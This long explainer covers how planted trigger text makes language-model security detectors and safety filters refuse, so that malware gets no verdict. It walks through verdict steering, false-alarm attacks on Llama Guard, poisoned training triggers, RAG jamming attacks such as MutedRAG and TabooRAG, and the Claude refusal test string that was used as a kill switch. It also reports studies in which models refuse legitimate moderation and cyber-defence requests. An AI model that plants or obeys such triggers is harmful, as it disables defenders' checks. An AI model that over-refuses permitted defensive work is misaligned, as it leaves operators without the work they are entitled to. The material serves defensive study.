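# Safety-policy triggering: how planted text makes AI security detectors refuse

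## How a language model works as a security detector and where refusals come from

Safety-policy triggering is a method of getting malicious files, emails and web pages past security software that relies on a language model. An attacker plants text in the material that the model will inspect. This trigger text usually contains a request for forbidden help or a well-known phrase from earlier attacks on language models. The model, or a filter around it, then refuses the whole task, so the software gets no verdict on whether the material is dangerous. Researchers named the technique in a February 2026 study of phishing detectors.

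A language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their largest models on their own servers and rent them out through an API, which lets another company's software send a request and get an answer. Older security tools often miss malware because they use static rules to match known patterns, and malware authors scramble their code to hide those patterns. A model can often work out what the scrambled code does and explain it in plain English. Cohen (2026), who works at the software-security company JFrog, reports in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* that many teams now have a model check suspicious software packages before they trust them.

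A security detector is a system in which a language model reads untrusted material and returns a verdict, such as malicious or benign. The operator is the company that runs the detector.

### From file to verdict

Suppose a developer wants to install a small package from npm, the public registry of JavaScript code, and their company checks every package first.

The detector first turns the package into text. It unpacks the archive and extracts the relevant parts, such as the code, the description and the script that runs on installation. For an email, it would decode the headers and the body. The text includes everything the package's author wrote, even code comments, which never run.

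Next the software builds the prompt, the full text that goes to the model. It pastes the file directly after the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), which in Cohen's typical version tell the model to act as a malware analyst and ask whether the file is dangerous. It then sends the prompt to the provider and waits for a response.

Software has to act on the model's answer, so operators usually ask for a fixed format, often JSON (a simple notation of named fields and values), with one field for the verdict. OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature holds a model to a format the operator has defined, but a refusal need not follow the format, and a reply that hits its length limit may break off before the format is complete. OpenAI also warns that a model will try to fill in the format even when the input does not suit it, and may make up values to do so. A format that allows only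 "malicious" and "benign" therefore gives the model no way to abstain within the format.

In the last step, the software quarantines the package, lets it through or raises an alert. Only the model call needs AI. The other steps are ordinary code, and that code determines whether a refusal does any damage.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A person would know that the operator's instructions come from an employer and the package from a stranger, but the model receives both as one run of text. Providers put markers between the parts and train models to give the operator's part more weight, which makes a model more likely to follow the operator but doesn't guarantee it. Microsoft describes the same weakness, saying that models join their inputs into a single stream and cannot reliably tell trusted commands from untrusted data.

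Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though it is part of the data. Cohen compares it to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the commands and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equally dependable way to separate instructions from data.

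Attackers who use prompt injection against a detector usually want a false benign verdict, so they plant text telling the model to report that the file is harmless. This technique, called verdict steering, works only if the model obeys. Trigger text works more easily because the model or a filter only has to recognise it as forbidden. A model that ignores every instruction in the file may still refuse to continue.

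For that reason, progress against prompt injection does not automatically reduce these refusals. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique transforms documents to show the model which text came from outside. In experiments with GPT models, it cut the success rate of injection attacks from over 50% to below 2%. Those figures cover planted instructions that the model followed, so they don't measure refusals.

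### Where a refusal can arise

The model itself can write the refusal. Developers train models on human feedback, rewarding the replies that people prefer, and this training teaches them to refuse certain requests. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, points out that the line between what a model accepts and refuses is hard to inspect because it comes from training, not an explicit rulebook. Mittal asked four models to state their rules for 45 categories of harm, and all four gave the same type of rule in only five categories.

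Mittal also gave the models harmless prompts that look toxic. Llama-3.3-70B refused 30% of them, GPT-4.1 48%, DeepSeek-V3.1 87% and o4-mini 100%. The exact rates need some caution because the paper gives two sizes for the prompt set (1,319 and 1,974), and all four models are now old. But the gaps are wide enough that one model may well refuse a file that another would classify.

Anything in the prompt, including the file, can trigger a trained refusal. The operator cannot switch it off, but can reword the instructions, change models or apply to a programme for defenders. OpenAI runs one called Daybreak. It supports approved defensive work, including malware analysis, but most of the usual safeguards still apply.

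Many providers also run a safety filter, a separate classifier that checks the text going into or coming out of the model and can block the response. Cohen stresses that this filter is not part of the model's judgment. The model may be able to analyse the file, but if the filter blocks the response first, the operator gets a refusal instead of an analysis.

An input filter checks the whole prompt, including both the operator's instructions and the file. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the policy areas its classifiers cover, including cyber harm and biological harm, and acknowledges that benign cybersecurity work can trigger the cyber category. A malware detector does this kind of work constantly. Anthropic blocks some dual-use security work (work that could help attackers as well as defenders) by default, but defenders can apply for an adjustment through its free Cyber Verification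 Program.

Under *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI's rules for models it rates as High or Critical for cybersecurity, a customer that sends enough suspicious traffic can temporarily lose access. If the customer has not labelled its requests with an identifier for each end user, the whole organisation can lose access. In a detector, the attacker writes the suspicious text but the defender holds the account, so the defender could be penalised for the attacker's text. OpenAI says that its safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate defensive work, and it accepts appeals.

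An output filter checks the reply, in some systems while the model is still writing it. This is a problem for detectors, because a good malware analysis has to discuss malware. In Cohen's tests on a malicious package, some replies had begun to note the suspicious code, and even the planted text, when the filter replaced them with a refusal. Anthropic tells customers to discard any text that arrived before the filter stopped the reply. OpenAI may instead hold back a streamed reply while it runs extra checks, and it shows no text if the reply fails them.

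Many companies reach models through a cloud platform, and the platforms add their own filters, generally with more controls. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a filter on Azure that grades prompts and replies for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, on a scale from safe to high severity. By default, it blocks anything at medium or above. Any customer can change that threshold, separately for prompts and replies, but only customers with special approval can switch the filter off, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. Google's *Safety settings* describes the filters on its Gemini API. The adjustable ones are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, while protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, are always on.

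Cloud platforms also offer filters for injection phrases. Microsoft's Prompt Shields has one shield for attacks by the user and another for instructions that a third party has hidden in a document. In Azure's older settings portal, the user shield is on by default and the document shield is off. That default suits a chatbot better than a detector, because a detector that pastes a suspicious file into the user's message puts the attacker's words where the user shield scans for attacks.

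The operator can set either shield to block the request or only annotate it. An annotation is useful to a detector because a file that contains an injection phrase is suspicious for that reason alone. In blocking mode, finding the phrase ends the analysis.

Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock, has a similar filter with adjustable strength and a detect-only mode. According to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, for some types of API call the filter examines only text the operator has wrapped in special tags, so it checks nothing if the operator forgets them.

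### What the software receives

A trained refusal normally arrives as ordinary text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* classes it as a standard text response, so the software receives an apparently successful reply containing an apology instead of a verdict. OpenAI's Structured Outputs puts the refusal in a separate field. Without such a field, refusals have to be identified by their wording. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) had to do this when they audited OpenAI and DeepSeek models for *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, so they compiled lists of telltale phrases by hand for each model and language.

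Each provider's filters send different technical signals. Some use HTTP status codes, the web's standard reply codes, in which 200 means success and 400 means the request had a problem.

| Service | When a filter blocks the input | When a filter stops the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API (Anthropic) | Status 200, stop reason "refusal", empty content | The same stop reason, possibly after partial text |
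| OpenAI API (OpenAI) | Error code "cyber_policy" for suspected cyber misuse | The same error partway through a stream, or finish reason "content_filter" with JSON that may be incomplete |
| Azure OpenAI (Microsoft) | Status 400, code "content_filter" | Status 200, finish reason "content_filter", usually no text unless the reply was streaming |
| Gemini API (Google) | Status 400, with a code such as "safety" or "jailbreak" | Status 400, code "safety", no text |
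| Bedrock (AWS) | A message that the operator wrote in advance | A message that the operator wrote in advance |

Software can miss a refusal under each convention. Claude's refusal counts as a success, and Anthropic warns that monitoring based only on error rates will miss it. In a batch job, a refused item is also labelled "succeeded". A 400 error looks like a programmer's mistake, so software may log it, skip the file and continue. Bedrock's message is ordinary text, so the detector will recognise it as a refusal only if the operator has programmed it to.

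Documentation does not always make blocks easy to identify. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes returned a 400 error about limited access "for safety reasons", a code that OpenAI's API documentation did not list. DeepSeek labelled its blocks as invalid requests, although the requests were correctly formatted. Google reports blocked Gemini prompts in two ways. The Gemini API returns an error, while Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a reply with a field that gives the reason for the block.

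An empty reply isn't necessarily a refusal either. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes empty replies that carry the normal stop reason, typically after the model has used a tool. A reply can also reach its length limit partway through the JSON. Engineers need to know the cause to fix the problem, but in each case the detector produces no verdict.

### Using forbidden content and mentioning it

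Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is large" uses the word, and "'Paris' has five letters" mentions it. The same distinction applies to forbidden requests. A person who asks a model for help with a weapon is using the request, while an operator who asks whether a file containing that request is malicious is only mentioning it. The operator does not want the forbidden help, and a correct verdict would not provide any.

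A filter that scores the whole input can easily miss that the file is being quoted. It computes one score, *s*(*p* + *d*), for the operator's instructions *p* and the file *d* together, and blocks the request if the score passes a threshold. The operator chooses *p*, which is short and stays the same from file to file, but the attacker chooses *d*. Unless the developers have trained the filter to recognize that *p* makes *d* a quotation, an alarming *d* will push the score over the threshold whatever the operator is asking.

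Neither Google's nor Microsoft's published scale accounts separately for the purpose of a request. Google rates the probability that content is unsafe and ignores how severe the harm would be. In its own example, "The robot punched me" may score higher than "The robot slashed me up." Microsoft rates severity instead.

Models can take the operator's purpose into account, since they work from the same instructions, but they sometimes fail to. Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues, a nearly pure case of mentioning content rather than using it. The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the time. For example, GPT-5 refused to repeat an article on capital punishment in Indonesia because of its graphic descriptions of violence.

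These rates do not directly predict how often detectors will refuse. Repeating a text is a different task from labelling it, and in 103 of the 166 refusals in GPT-4.1's first run, the stated reason was the article's length. However, trigger text, unlike those articles, is written solely to cause refusals.

Providers cannot simply exempt quoted material from their filters, because people looking for forbidden help would then put their requests in quotation marks.

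### Malicious, benign or no verdict

A detector can judge material malicious, judge it benign or give no verdict. "No verdict" covers a refusal by the model, a block by a filter and any output the software cannot read. When there is no verdict, a detector fails open if it lets the material through and fails closed if it holds it back.

Azure's content filter fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request complete without it and reports this in one field of an otherwise normal reply. OpenAI recommends that customers whose models can take sensitive security actions make their systems fail closed when the review of an action is unavailable.

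Code often fails open without anyone deciding it should. Suppose a company's detector blocks a package if the verdict field reads "malicious" and otherwise installs it. An attacker publishes a package that steals passwords and contains trigger text. When a developer requests the package, the detector sends it off for analysis, but the provider's input filter blocks the prompt and the software gets back status 200 with empty content. Because the reply has no verdict field, the detector installs the package, and the company's dashboard counts the scan as clean. The model never analysed the file. If the rule had been to install only when the verdict reads "benign", the same refusal would have left the package waiting for a person to review it.

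That one line of code can greatly change how many malicious packages a company installs. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 malicious packages contain trigger text, and the detector refuses to judge 60 of them and catches 95% of the other 40, or 38. The company installs 62 malicious packages if the detector fails open, but only two if it fails closed, with the 60 refused packages held for review. Failing closed also delays harmless packages that set off filters, and an attacker who can cause refusals at will can flood the review queue.

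## 2024 to May 2026: filter false alarms and a test string used to block models

A safety filter can err by letting a harmful request through (a false negative) or blocking a harmless one (a false positive). In 2024, security researchers worried mostly about false negatives. They looked for jailbreaks, prompts that get forbidden content out of a model despite its safeguards, and designed defences against them. False positives annoyed honest users, but it was hard to see who would gain from them.

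### Causing false alarms on purpose

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, a project they began in 2024, asked whether an attacker could cause false positives deliberately. If a filter blocks everything a user sends, that user has lost the service. Security engineers call this denial of service. (Other attacks get there by exhausting a guardrail's computing budget.)

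In their main scenario, a server runs the model and its filter, and the attacker cannot tamper with either. The user's client software adds a stored template to every prompt. The attacker slips a short piece of text into that template, perhaps by exploiting a bug in the client or offering a doctored template for download, so every request the user then sends includes that text.

The filter *f* returns 1 for unsafe input and 0 for safe input. For a harmless prompt *u*, an original template *t* and an altered template *t′*, the attacker wants *f*(*u* + *t*) = 0 and *f*(*u* + *t′*) = 1. The same alteration should work for every harmless prompt. It should also be short and look innocent, in case the user reads the template.

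An attacker who targets a security detector doesn't need to break into anything, because the detector itself puts the attacker's file into the prompt. The attacker also gains more than in the 2024 scenario, where a user loses access to a chatbot, because a detector that fails open lets malware in.

Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of Llama Guard, a family of safety filters from Meta that anyone can download, and Vicuna, a small open model trained to refuse some requests. Their harmless prompts included general questions, programming tasks, maths problems and reading comprehension. A program started from an openly harmful request and changed it in small steps, keeping the versions that still set off the filter but were shorter and harder to recognise. With access to the filter's internals, it produced text of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of user requests.

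The attack worked better on newer filters. Averaged over the study's seven settings, it blocked 75.5% of requests on the first Llama Guard, 89.5% on the second and 93.2% on the third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the developers had paid too little attention to false positives. Searching for obviously toxic words would not have helped much. When the researchers banned a list of such words from the planted text, it still blocked between 82% and 98% of requests on Llama Guard 3.

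The attack was much weaker against commercial models, whose internals are secret. An attacker who could only send queries and read the replies blocked 16% to 53% of requests on GPT-3.5 and no more than 16% on GPT-4o. Text tuned on Llama Guard 3 blocked 65.8% of requests on the closely related Llama Guard 2, but only 0.7% on GPT-4o. The researchers hypothesize that GPT-4o's stronger reasoning protected it from text that made little sense.

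The researchers also tried tampering with the model's training. After training on twenty poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 refused 78% of requests that contained an innocent-looking trigger sentence. With the same method, GPT-4o refused only 12.5%.

None of these figures measures how often detectors refuse. The attack worked best on short prompts. The tests used user prompts of about 100 to 3,000 characters, and many software packages are far longer.

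The study also tested two jailbreak defences from other researchers. One randomly changes the input to try to break the planted text. The other adds defensive text tuned to counteract the attack. Both lowered the attack's success rate, but with the defensive text, and with one form of the random changes, the filters caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless ones.

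### Documents that stop a model from answering

Many companies connect a model to a collection of documents, such as a wiki or a set of support articles. When a user asks a question, the software searches the collection, pastes the best matches into the prompt and has the model answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If outsiders can add to the collection, an attacker can get text into the prompt by publishing a document there.

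Avital Shafran, Roei Schuster and Vitaly Shmatikov used this opening for their jamming attack. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how the attacker adds a string of near-gibberish to a document and refines it by trial and error against the target system. In their own tests, this took an average of 3,913 model calls per question the attacker wanted to block. So many calls could give the attacker away, and simple checks for unnatural text can spot the gibberish.

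MutedRAG, which Pan Suo and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no trial and error. Its document directs the model to an openly dangerous request, and the model refuses because of its safety training. Of the early attacks, MutedRAG most resembles the trigger text later found in malware.

Li and colleagues compared both attacks with their own, TabooRAG, which they released in March 2026. A TabooRAG document reads like ordinary prose, with no gibberish or instruction to refuse. It presents the answer to a harmless question as risky to give out because of physical harm, social bias or a legal restriction. In one example, a user asks who somebody is, and the model declines to answer because the planted document describes a court order protecting the person's identity.

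The attacker prepares each document on a private imitation of the target. An attacker-controlled model first writes documents like those the real system would probably find. It then drafts a blocking document and checks that the search ranks it highly enough. If so, a stand-in model tries to answer the question, to test whether the document blocks an answer. If the document fails either check, the attacker's model drafts another using a record of what went wrong. The attacker saves successful approaches in a library for use on similar questions. Without this library, the attack's success on GPT-5.2 fell from 76.3% to 46.3% on one set of questions. The process takes about nine model calls per question, and the attacker never has to query the real target.

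The tests covered nine models and 200 questions from each of three public datasets. The researchers left out questions a model could not answer even without an attack. They also included the WDoS attack, which comes from a 2025 benchmark and wraps an instruction to refuse in a safety warning. In one condition, they screened new documents with Prompt-Guard, Meta's classifier for prompt injection, before adding them to the collection. The table uses figures from a revised version of the paper and gives the lowest and highest share of questions blocked across the three datasets.

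| Attack | Llama-3-8B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | 29.6–63.7% | 19.5–25.2% | 4.6–6.5% |
| MutedRAG | 68.4–74.8% | 2.0–5.6% | 0.0–3.1% |
| WDoS | 20.8–94.7% | 8.5–87.7% | 0.0–1.3% |
| TabooRAG | 53.0–61.6% | 68.5–94.5% | 67.8–76.0% |

MutedRAG worked well on Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, but hardly at all on GPT-5.2. TabooRAG worked better on GPT-5.2 than on Llama-3-8B, so testing only crude attacks like MutedRAG could have wrongly suggested that better models were solving the problem. Screening for injection barely affected TabooRAG on two of the datasets because its documents contain no instructions to detect.

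Other defences also gave uneven results. Rewording the user's question cut TabooRAG's success rate from 68.5% to 43.8% on one dataset but made little difference on the other two. A fake-news classifier helped on two datasets but not the third. Double-checking the model's refusals lowered the success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, because the planted document gave a believable reason to refuse.

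### Whether shared safety training explains the transfer

A document prepared on one model often worked on others. Documents tuned against Llama-3-8B, for example, blocked 83.3% of questions on GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues attribute this to "alignment homogeneity". Developers train their models to avoid similar categories of harm, so a topic that triggers a refusal in one model will probably trigger one in others.

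This explanation is plausible. It fits the fact that a meaningful warning transfers widely, while the near-nonsense text in the 2024 study hardly transferred to GPT-4o.

The researchers also tested whether they could predict if a document would block a given model, using only results from models in other families. The predictions scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The wording of the questions and documents could not account for this. A predictor that used only their vocabulary did no better than chance within a given dataset and model, while one that used the other models' results scored 0.79.

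Still, the models differed a good deal. Their average agreement on which documents blocked them was 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Documents tuned on GPT-5.2 blocked 90.7% of questions on that model but only 53% to 68% on the other eight. Answers from the four models that Mittal questioned rarely all described the same type of rule. Models may behave more alike than their stated rules suggest, but that result is a reason not to assume they share a single boundary.

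Li and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the model declines to answer or says it can't, which it might do for reasons unrelated to safety, such as contradictions between its documents. They therefore also examined the internal activity of five open models. TabooRAG documents shifted this activity towards the pattern associated with refusing harmful requests, and did so more consistently than the earlier attacks. This supports the safety explanation for those five models, but they did not examine GPT-5.2 this way.

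One document can block many models, and similar safety training is probably part of the reason. These experiments don't show how large a part, because all nine models in the comparison had safety training. Isolating its effect would require running the same documents on versions of the models without it.

The results are even less certain to apply to security detectors. TabooRAG works by making an answer look dangerous to reveal, which is harder when the answer is a detector's verdict on a file, such as "malicious."

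### A test string that stopped Claude

In early 2026, anyone who wanted to stop Anthropic's Claude models had a much easier option, and it came from Anthropic's own documentation.

Starting with Claude 4, a safety filter could cut off a reply partway through without explanation. Developers needed to test how their software handled this, but requests bad enough to set off the filter are unpleasant to write and don't give the same result every time. Anthropic therefore published a test string, a long and otherwise meaningless sequence of characters that reliably produced a refusal. In its September 2025 documentation, Anthropic told developers to send the string as their prompt.

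The string also stopped Claude when it appeared in a web page or file that Claude was reading, because the API did not distinguish a developer's test from a stranger's text in the same prompt.

In January 2026, the security researcher Lizzie Moratti, who posts as morattisec, reported that people could apparently stop Claude by giving it a link to the documentation page and asking what it was. Moratti expected that someone could put the string in malware to prevent analysis. The blogger Aphyr added it to every page of a personal site, hoping to reduce AI-generated spam. When Aphyr asked Claude about one of those pages, the chat paused with a notice that the safety filters had flagged it.

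Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes how the string could disrupt an automated audit. A company has a model read a design document or source code and decide which checks to run. If the text contains the string, the model stops before choosing any checks, and the run's record can look like a normal completion.

Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, calls this an integration risk and says Claude itself was not vulnerable. That is partly fair, because customers could have removed the string before sending text to Claude. But Anthropic had created a plain-text string that could end a conversation no matter who wrote it, and customers had to know about it to protect themselves.

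Frichette also points out that the string could reveal which company's model a product used. If the product stopped working when it read the string, it was probably running on Claude.

*The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) is a detailed account of one attack, written by a Claude-based agent that had been editing Wikipedia. Someone put the string on the agent's talk page, with a comment that it was time to test the "claude killswitch". According to the post, every scheduled run that fetched the page then failed without an error message, and finding the cause took twelve hours. The logs did show violations of Anthropic's usage policy, so the first response was to take the Wikipedia task away from the agent, but the failures continued.

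Gizmodo reported that the kill switch had not worked. Both accounts could be partly right if the string ended individual sessions but the agent later carried on, and neither settles the matter. Still, the post describes a believable way for an operator to lose time, because a run stopped by the string looks much like one stopped by a timeout or a bug.

### Why the refusals continued

Removing the Wikipedia task did not help because, according to clawtom, text from earlier runs was still in the agent's stored context. The agent's operator, Bryan Jacobs, had to clear that text and change the code to replace the string in future.

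A model does not store a conversation between requests, so the customer's software normally resends the earlier messages with each new one, and the filter scans them all. If an earlier message contains the string, the filter detects it again, even when the latest question is harmless. Anthropic told customers that refusals would continue until they removed or changed the refused message.

Suppose a detector checks 50 packages in one long conversation, and the third contains the string. Claude refuses to check the third package and the remaining 47, because the string stays in the conversation history. The attacker has blocked 48 verdicts with one package. If the detector starts a new conversation for each package, the attacker blocks only one.

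Ordinary text that sets off a filter can have the same effect. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that security researchers using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had begun having their work blocked. If Claude treated anything earlier in the conversation as a violation, it could reject even a simple follow-up message, and the researchers had to restart the session.

Refusals can therefore persist through a conversation even though the test string is no longer in use. In November 2026, Anthropic still told customers to reset the conversation after a refusal by removing or rewording the message that caused it or by clearing the history.

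### Use in malware, and the patch

Moratti's prediction seems to have come true within months. Frichette lists the string as a technique seen in the wild and refers to a piece of malware under the label "vibe reversing". Frichette does not explain in the one-line entry how the malware spread or whether the string ever stopped a detector, so the entry is evidence only that someone tried the idea.

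According to Frichette, Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, and the string no longer caused the error. Anthropic's documentation page *Streaming refusals* included the string in September 2025, but a copy from 13 May 2026 does not.

Frichette does not explain how the patch works. A commenter on Aphyr's blog had suggested letting the test work only from a separate part of the API request and ignoring the string in the text that the model reads. Developers could then still run the test without letting web page authors trigger it. The same principle protects databases from SQL injection. A test signal is much easier to separate than a model's instructions because it doesn't need to be language.

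### The antivirus test file

The antivirus industry had faced the same testing problem decades earlier. Customers wanted to check that their antivirus software worked, but sending them real viruses was unacceptable. Researchers at two organisations, EICAR and CARO, agreed on a harmless file that antivirus products would treat as a virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works.

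The EICAR file is a program of 68 printable characters. They must come at the start of the file, and only blank characters such as spaces and line breaks may follow, up to a total of 128 characters. A longer document that quotes the string doesn't count as an EICAR file. SANS Internet Storm Center, a site that tracks security threats, notes that under this convention an antivirus program should not react to the string inside another program.

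Not every vendor followed the rule. Abrams (1999) found that most scanners ignored the string if anything came before it, but knew of one that needed only the first 30 characters and, in some configurations, seemed to detect them whatever came before. EICAR and the vendors refined the definition in 2003.

Developers were told to send the Claude string as their whole prompt, but it also worked in the middle of someone else's document. A rule like EICAR's, making the string work only as the entire prompt, would have let developers keep testing with it and prevented most of the abuse.

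The strings differ even more in what happens after a match. When an antivirus program finds the EICAR string, it raises an alarm and usually quarantines the file, so including the string would only make malware easier to catch. When Claude processed its test string, the software calling it got no verdict, and a detector that failed open would let the file through. The clawtom post also points to a difference in who runs the test. People use the EICAR file on their own scanners, whereas the agent came across the refusal string on a page that a stranger had edited.

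### Fixed triggers and filter judgements

The Claude string was a fixed trigger, so the same characters were supposed to produce the same refusal every time. A filter that blocks forbidden requests classifies text by its meaning, and the result can vary with the model, the surrounding text and the current settings. Olejnik makes this distinction, describing ordinary safety keywords as less predictable than reserved strings because they depend on policy and context.

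A fixed trigger is reliable for an attacker but easy for defenders to counter. They can find it with a plain text search before the file reaches the model. The string also affects only one company's models, and that company can disable it for everyone at once. Finding it in a software package is a good reason for suspicion but not proof of malice, because blogs and documentation also quote it.

Text that depends on a filter's judgement may fail more often, but a defender can't search for every possible version of it. The provider can't simply turn off the filter's response to such text either, because the filter exists to block that kind of content. The failed defences in the 2024 study show how much harm a poorly designed fix can do.

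Anthropic could retire its test string without weakening any protection, because the string never represented anything harmful. In June, *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) described malware that carried forbidden content, for which Anthropic has no such easy fix.

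## 2025 to June 2026: refusals in legitimate moderation and security work

Moderators and security analysts handle hateful, violent or malicious material every day. When they pass it to a language model, the model sometimes refuses to help, so a company can be left without a verdict even when there is no attacker. Several groups of researchers measured these refusals in 2025 and the first half of 2026. Their results give a rough idea of how readily models refuse this kind of work, and why.

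### Hateful memes

Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as a moderator on 500 memes from the Hateful Memes Challenge, a public dataset that labels each meme as hateful or not. Many of the memes are difficult because the picture and the caption are each harmless alone. The system prompt described the model as an expert in content analysis for safety. The model had to describe the picture and the text, explain how they interact, and end with a verdict of "Hateful" or "Not Hateful".

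After the researchers dropped faulty files and replies they could not parse, 487 memes remained. The model refused to label 144 of them (30%) and gave a generic apology, even though the instructions made it clear that the operator wanted a label and not more hate speech.

To find out what had set off the refusals, Selvanayagam and Kurti sent each of the 144 pictures again without its caption and asked for a neutral description. The model refused 72 pictures and described the other 72. They attributed the original refusals to the picture in the first group and to the caption in the second. The refused pictures included a photograph of Hitler, but also a Pride parade, a stock photo of a man in a suit and a popular image of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing. The captions they blamed included a harmless line about Indians since independence in 1947.

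They conclude that GPT-4o mini has separate filters for pictures and text, which act before the model can consider the two together. The experiment doesn't establish this, because they never sent the captions alone. The second request also left out the instruction to look for hate, and that instruction may have contributed to the first refusal. An apology in ordinary text could also be a refusal the model learned in training, with no filter involved.

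They counted every refusal as a "Hateful" verdict with 90% confidence, because they assumed the safety system reacts to hateful content. In a live system, this approach would fail closed. It would keep hateful memes off the site, but it would also make refusals look like successful detections.

The effect on the results could be large. The published table of right and wrong answers is described as excluding refusals, but its entries add up to 487, so it seems to include them. It shows the model catching 113 of 125 hateful memes, or 90%, while wrongly flagging 104 harmless ones. If 144 of those 217 "Hateful" verdicts were really refusals, the model classified only 73 memes as hateful. In that case, it correctly identified at most 58% of the hateful memes, and at least 31 of the memes it refused to classify were harmless.

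Selvanayagam and Kurti also noticed that an attacker could exploit this behaviour by pairing content with something known to cause refusals. They did not test the idea.

### Harmless tasks on harmful text

Models often continue with a task when the text they are given is harmful. For *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), Chu, Qu and colleagues collected 1,357 harmful passages in ten categories, including hate, self-harm and violence. They asked nine models to perform nine ordinary tasks on each passage, such as translating, summarising or explaining it. OpenAI's moderation classifier judged whether each reply was harmful.

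Gemini 3 Pro produced a harmful translation for 61% of the passages and Qwen3 for 96%. Averaged over all nine tasks, 36% of GPT-5.2's replies were harmful, compared with 22% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 4% for Llama 3. These figures don't measure refusals directly, because a harmless reply might be a refusal, a bland summary or a confused answer. But a harmful translation shows that the model translated the passage, so harmful text in the input does not reliably stop a model.

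In a smaller test with 94 hateful passages and six older models, the researchers told the models to check the safety of the text before translating it. The rate of harmful translations fell to below 5% on five models and from 100% to 28% on the sixth, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models could evidently recognise the hateful text, but often did not act on this unless asked to check.

A security detector's instructions always include such a check, which may make a refusal more likely. But Chu and colleagues also found that the models' safety judgements agreed with what they did next in over 93% of cases. A model could therefore judge a passage harmful and then decline to translate it, but a detector needs only the judgement.

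Chu and colleagues regard it as an ethical failure when a model continues a task after coming across harmful material. They point to a professional code that requires human translators to refuse work that could harm the public. This is reasonable for translation, since a translated bomb manual reaches new readers. It would be a bad rule for a detector, because labeling text "malicious" doesn't spread anything dangerous, and an attacker wants the detector to stop. Developers who train models to stop at harmful content would need to teach them to distinguish between these tasks.

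### Refusals in a cyber defence competition

The largest study of security work comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional security testers. The organisers authorise all the activity, so every request for help came from a legitimate defender. Each conversation consisted of one request and one reply.

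The researchers sorted the requests by task and searched them for 11 attack-related words, including "exploit" and "payload". They also searched for any statement that the work was authorised, such as a mention of the competition or of being on the blue team (the defenders).

| Conversations | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.6% |
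| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Malware analysis is the task closest to a security detector's, and the models refused about a third of those requests. They refused none of the log analysis requests, which seldom need attack terminology.

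According to the paper, the 12.2% refusal rate already includes degraded answers, such as replies that deflect the question and generic advice that avoids the details, as well as flat refusals. Campbell's (2026) blog post about the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, instead calls the 12.2% "outright refusal" and says that degraded answers would push the figure higher.

A program identified refusals by searching the replies for set phrases, and three of the researchers checked it on 200 replies. The program counted half of those as refusals, while the researchers counted 35%. Campbell and colleagues therefore describe their rates as upper bounds, but that may not be right. A plain random sample would have contained about 24 flagged replies, not 100, so the sample probably included extra flagged ones. The published agreement rate implies that 35 of the 100 flagged replies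 were not refusals and that five of the 100 unflagged replies were. If the program made errors at the same rates across the whole dataset, they would nearly cancel out, and the overall refusal rate would stay close to 12%.

The errors could still distort the comparisons between tasks. The program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "potentially malicious" or "could be used for". A good answer about malware may well contain either phrase, so the 34.3% for malware analysis could include replies that did what the student wanted.

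### What the correlations can show

Based on the published percentages, attack vocabulary seems to play a smaller role in refusals than Campbell and colleagues claim when they call it the dominant predictor. The overall refusal rate (12.2%) is so close to the rate for requests without attack words (11.2%) that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests can have contained any. Those requests account for roughly 36 of the 291 refusals. The other 255 or so followed requests that contained no words from the list.

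In another analysis that supports the same conclusion, the researchers trained simple programs to predict which requests a model would refuse. A program based only on attack words and statements of authorisation scored 0.572, where 0.5 is chance. One based on a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The researchers conclude that models react to how closely a request resembles a harmful one rather than to individual words. This explanation fits the data better than a keyword rule, but the summary also captures the request's topic, and refusal rates differed greatly between topics.

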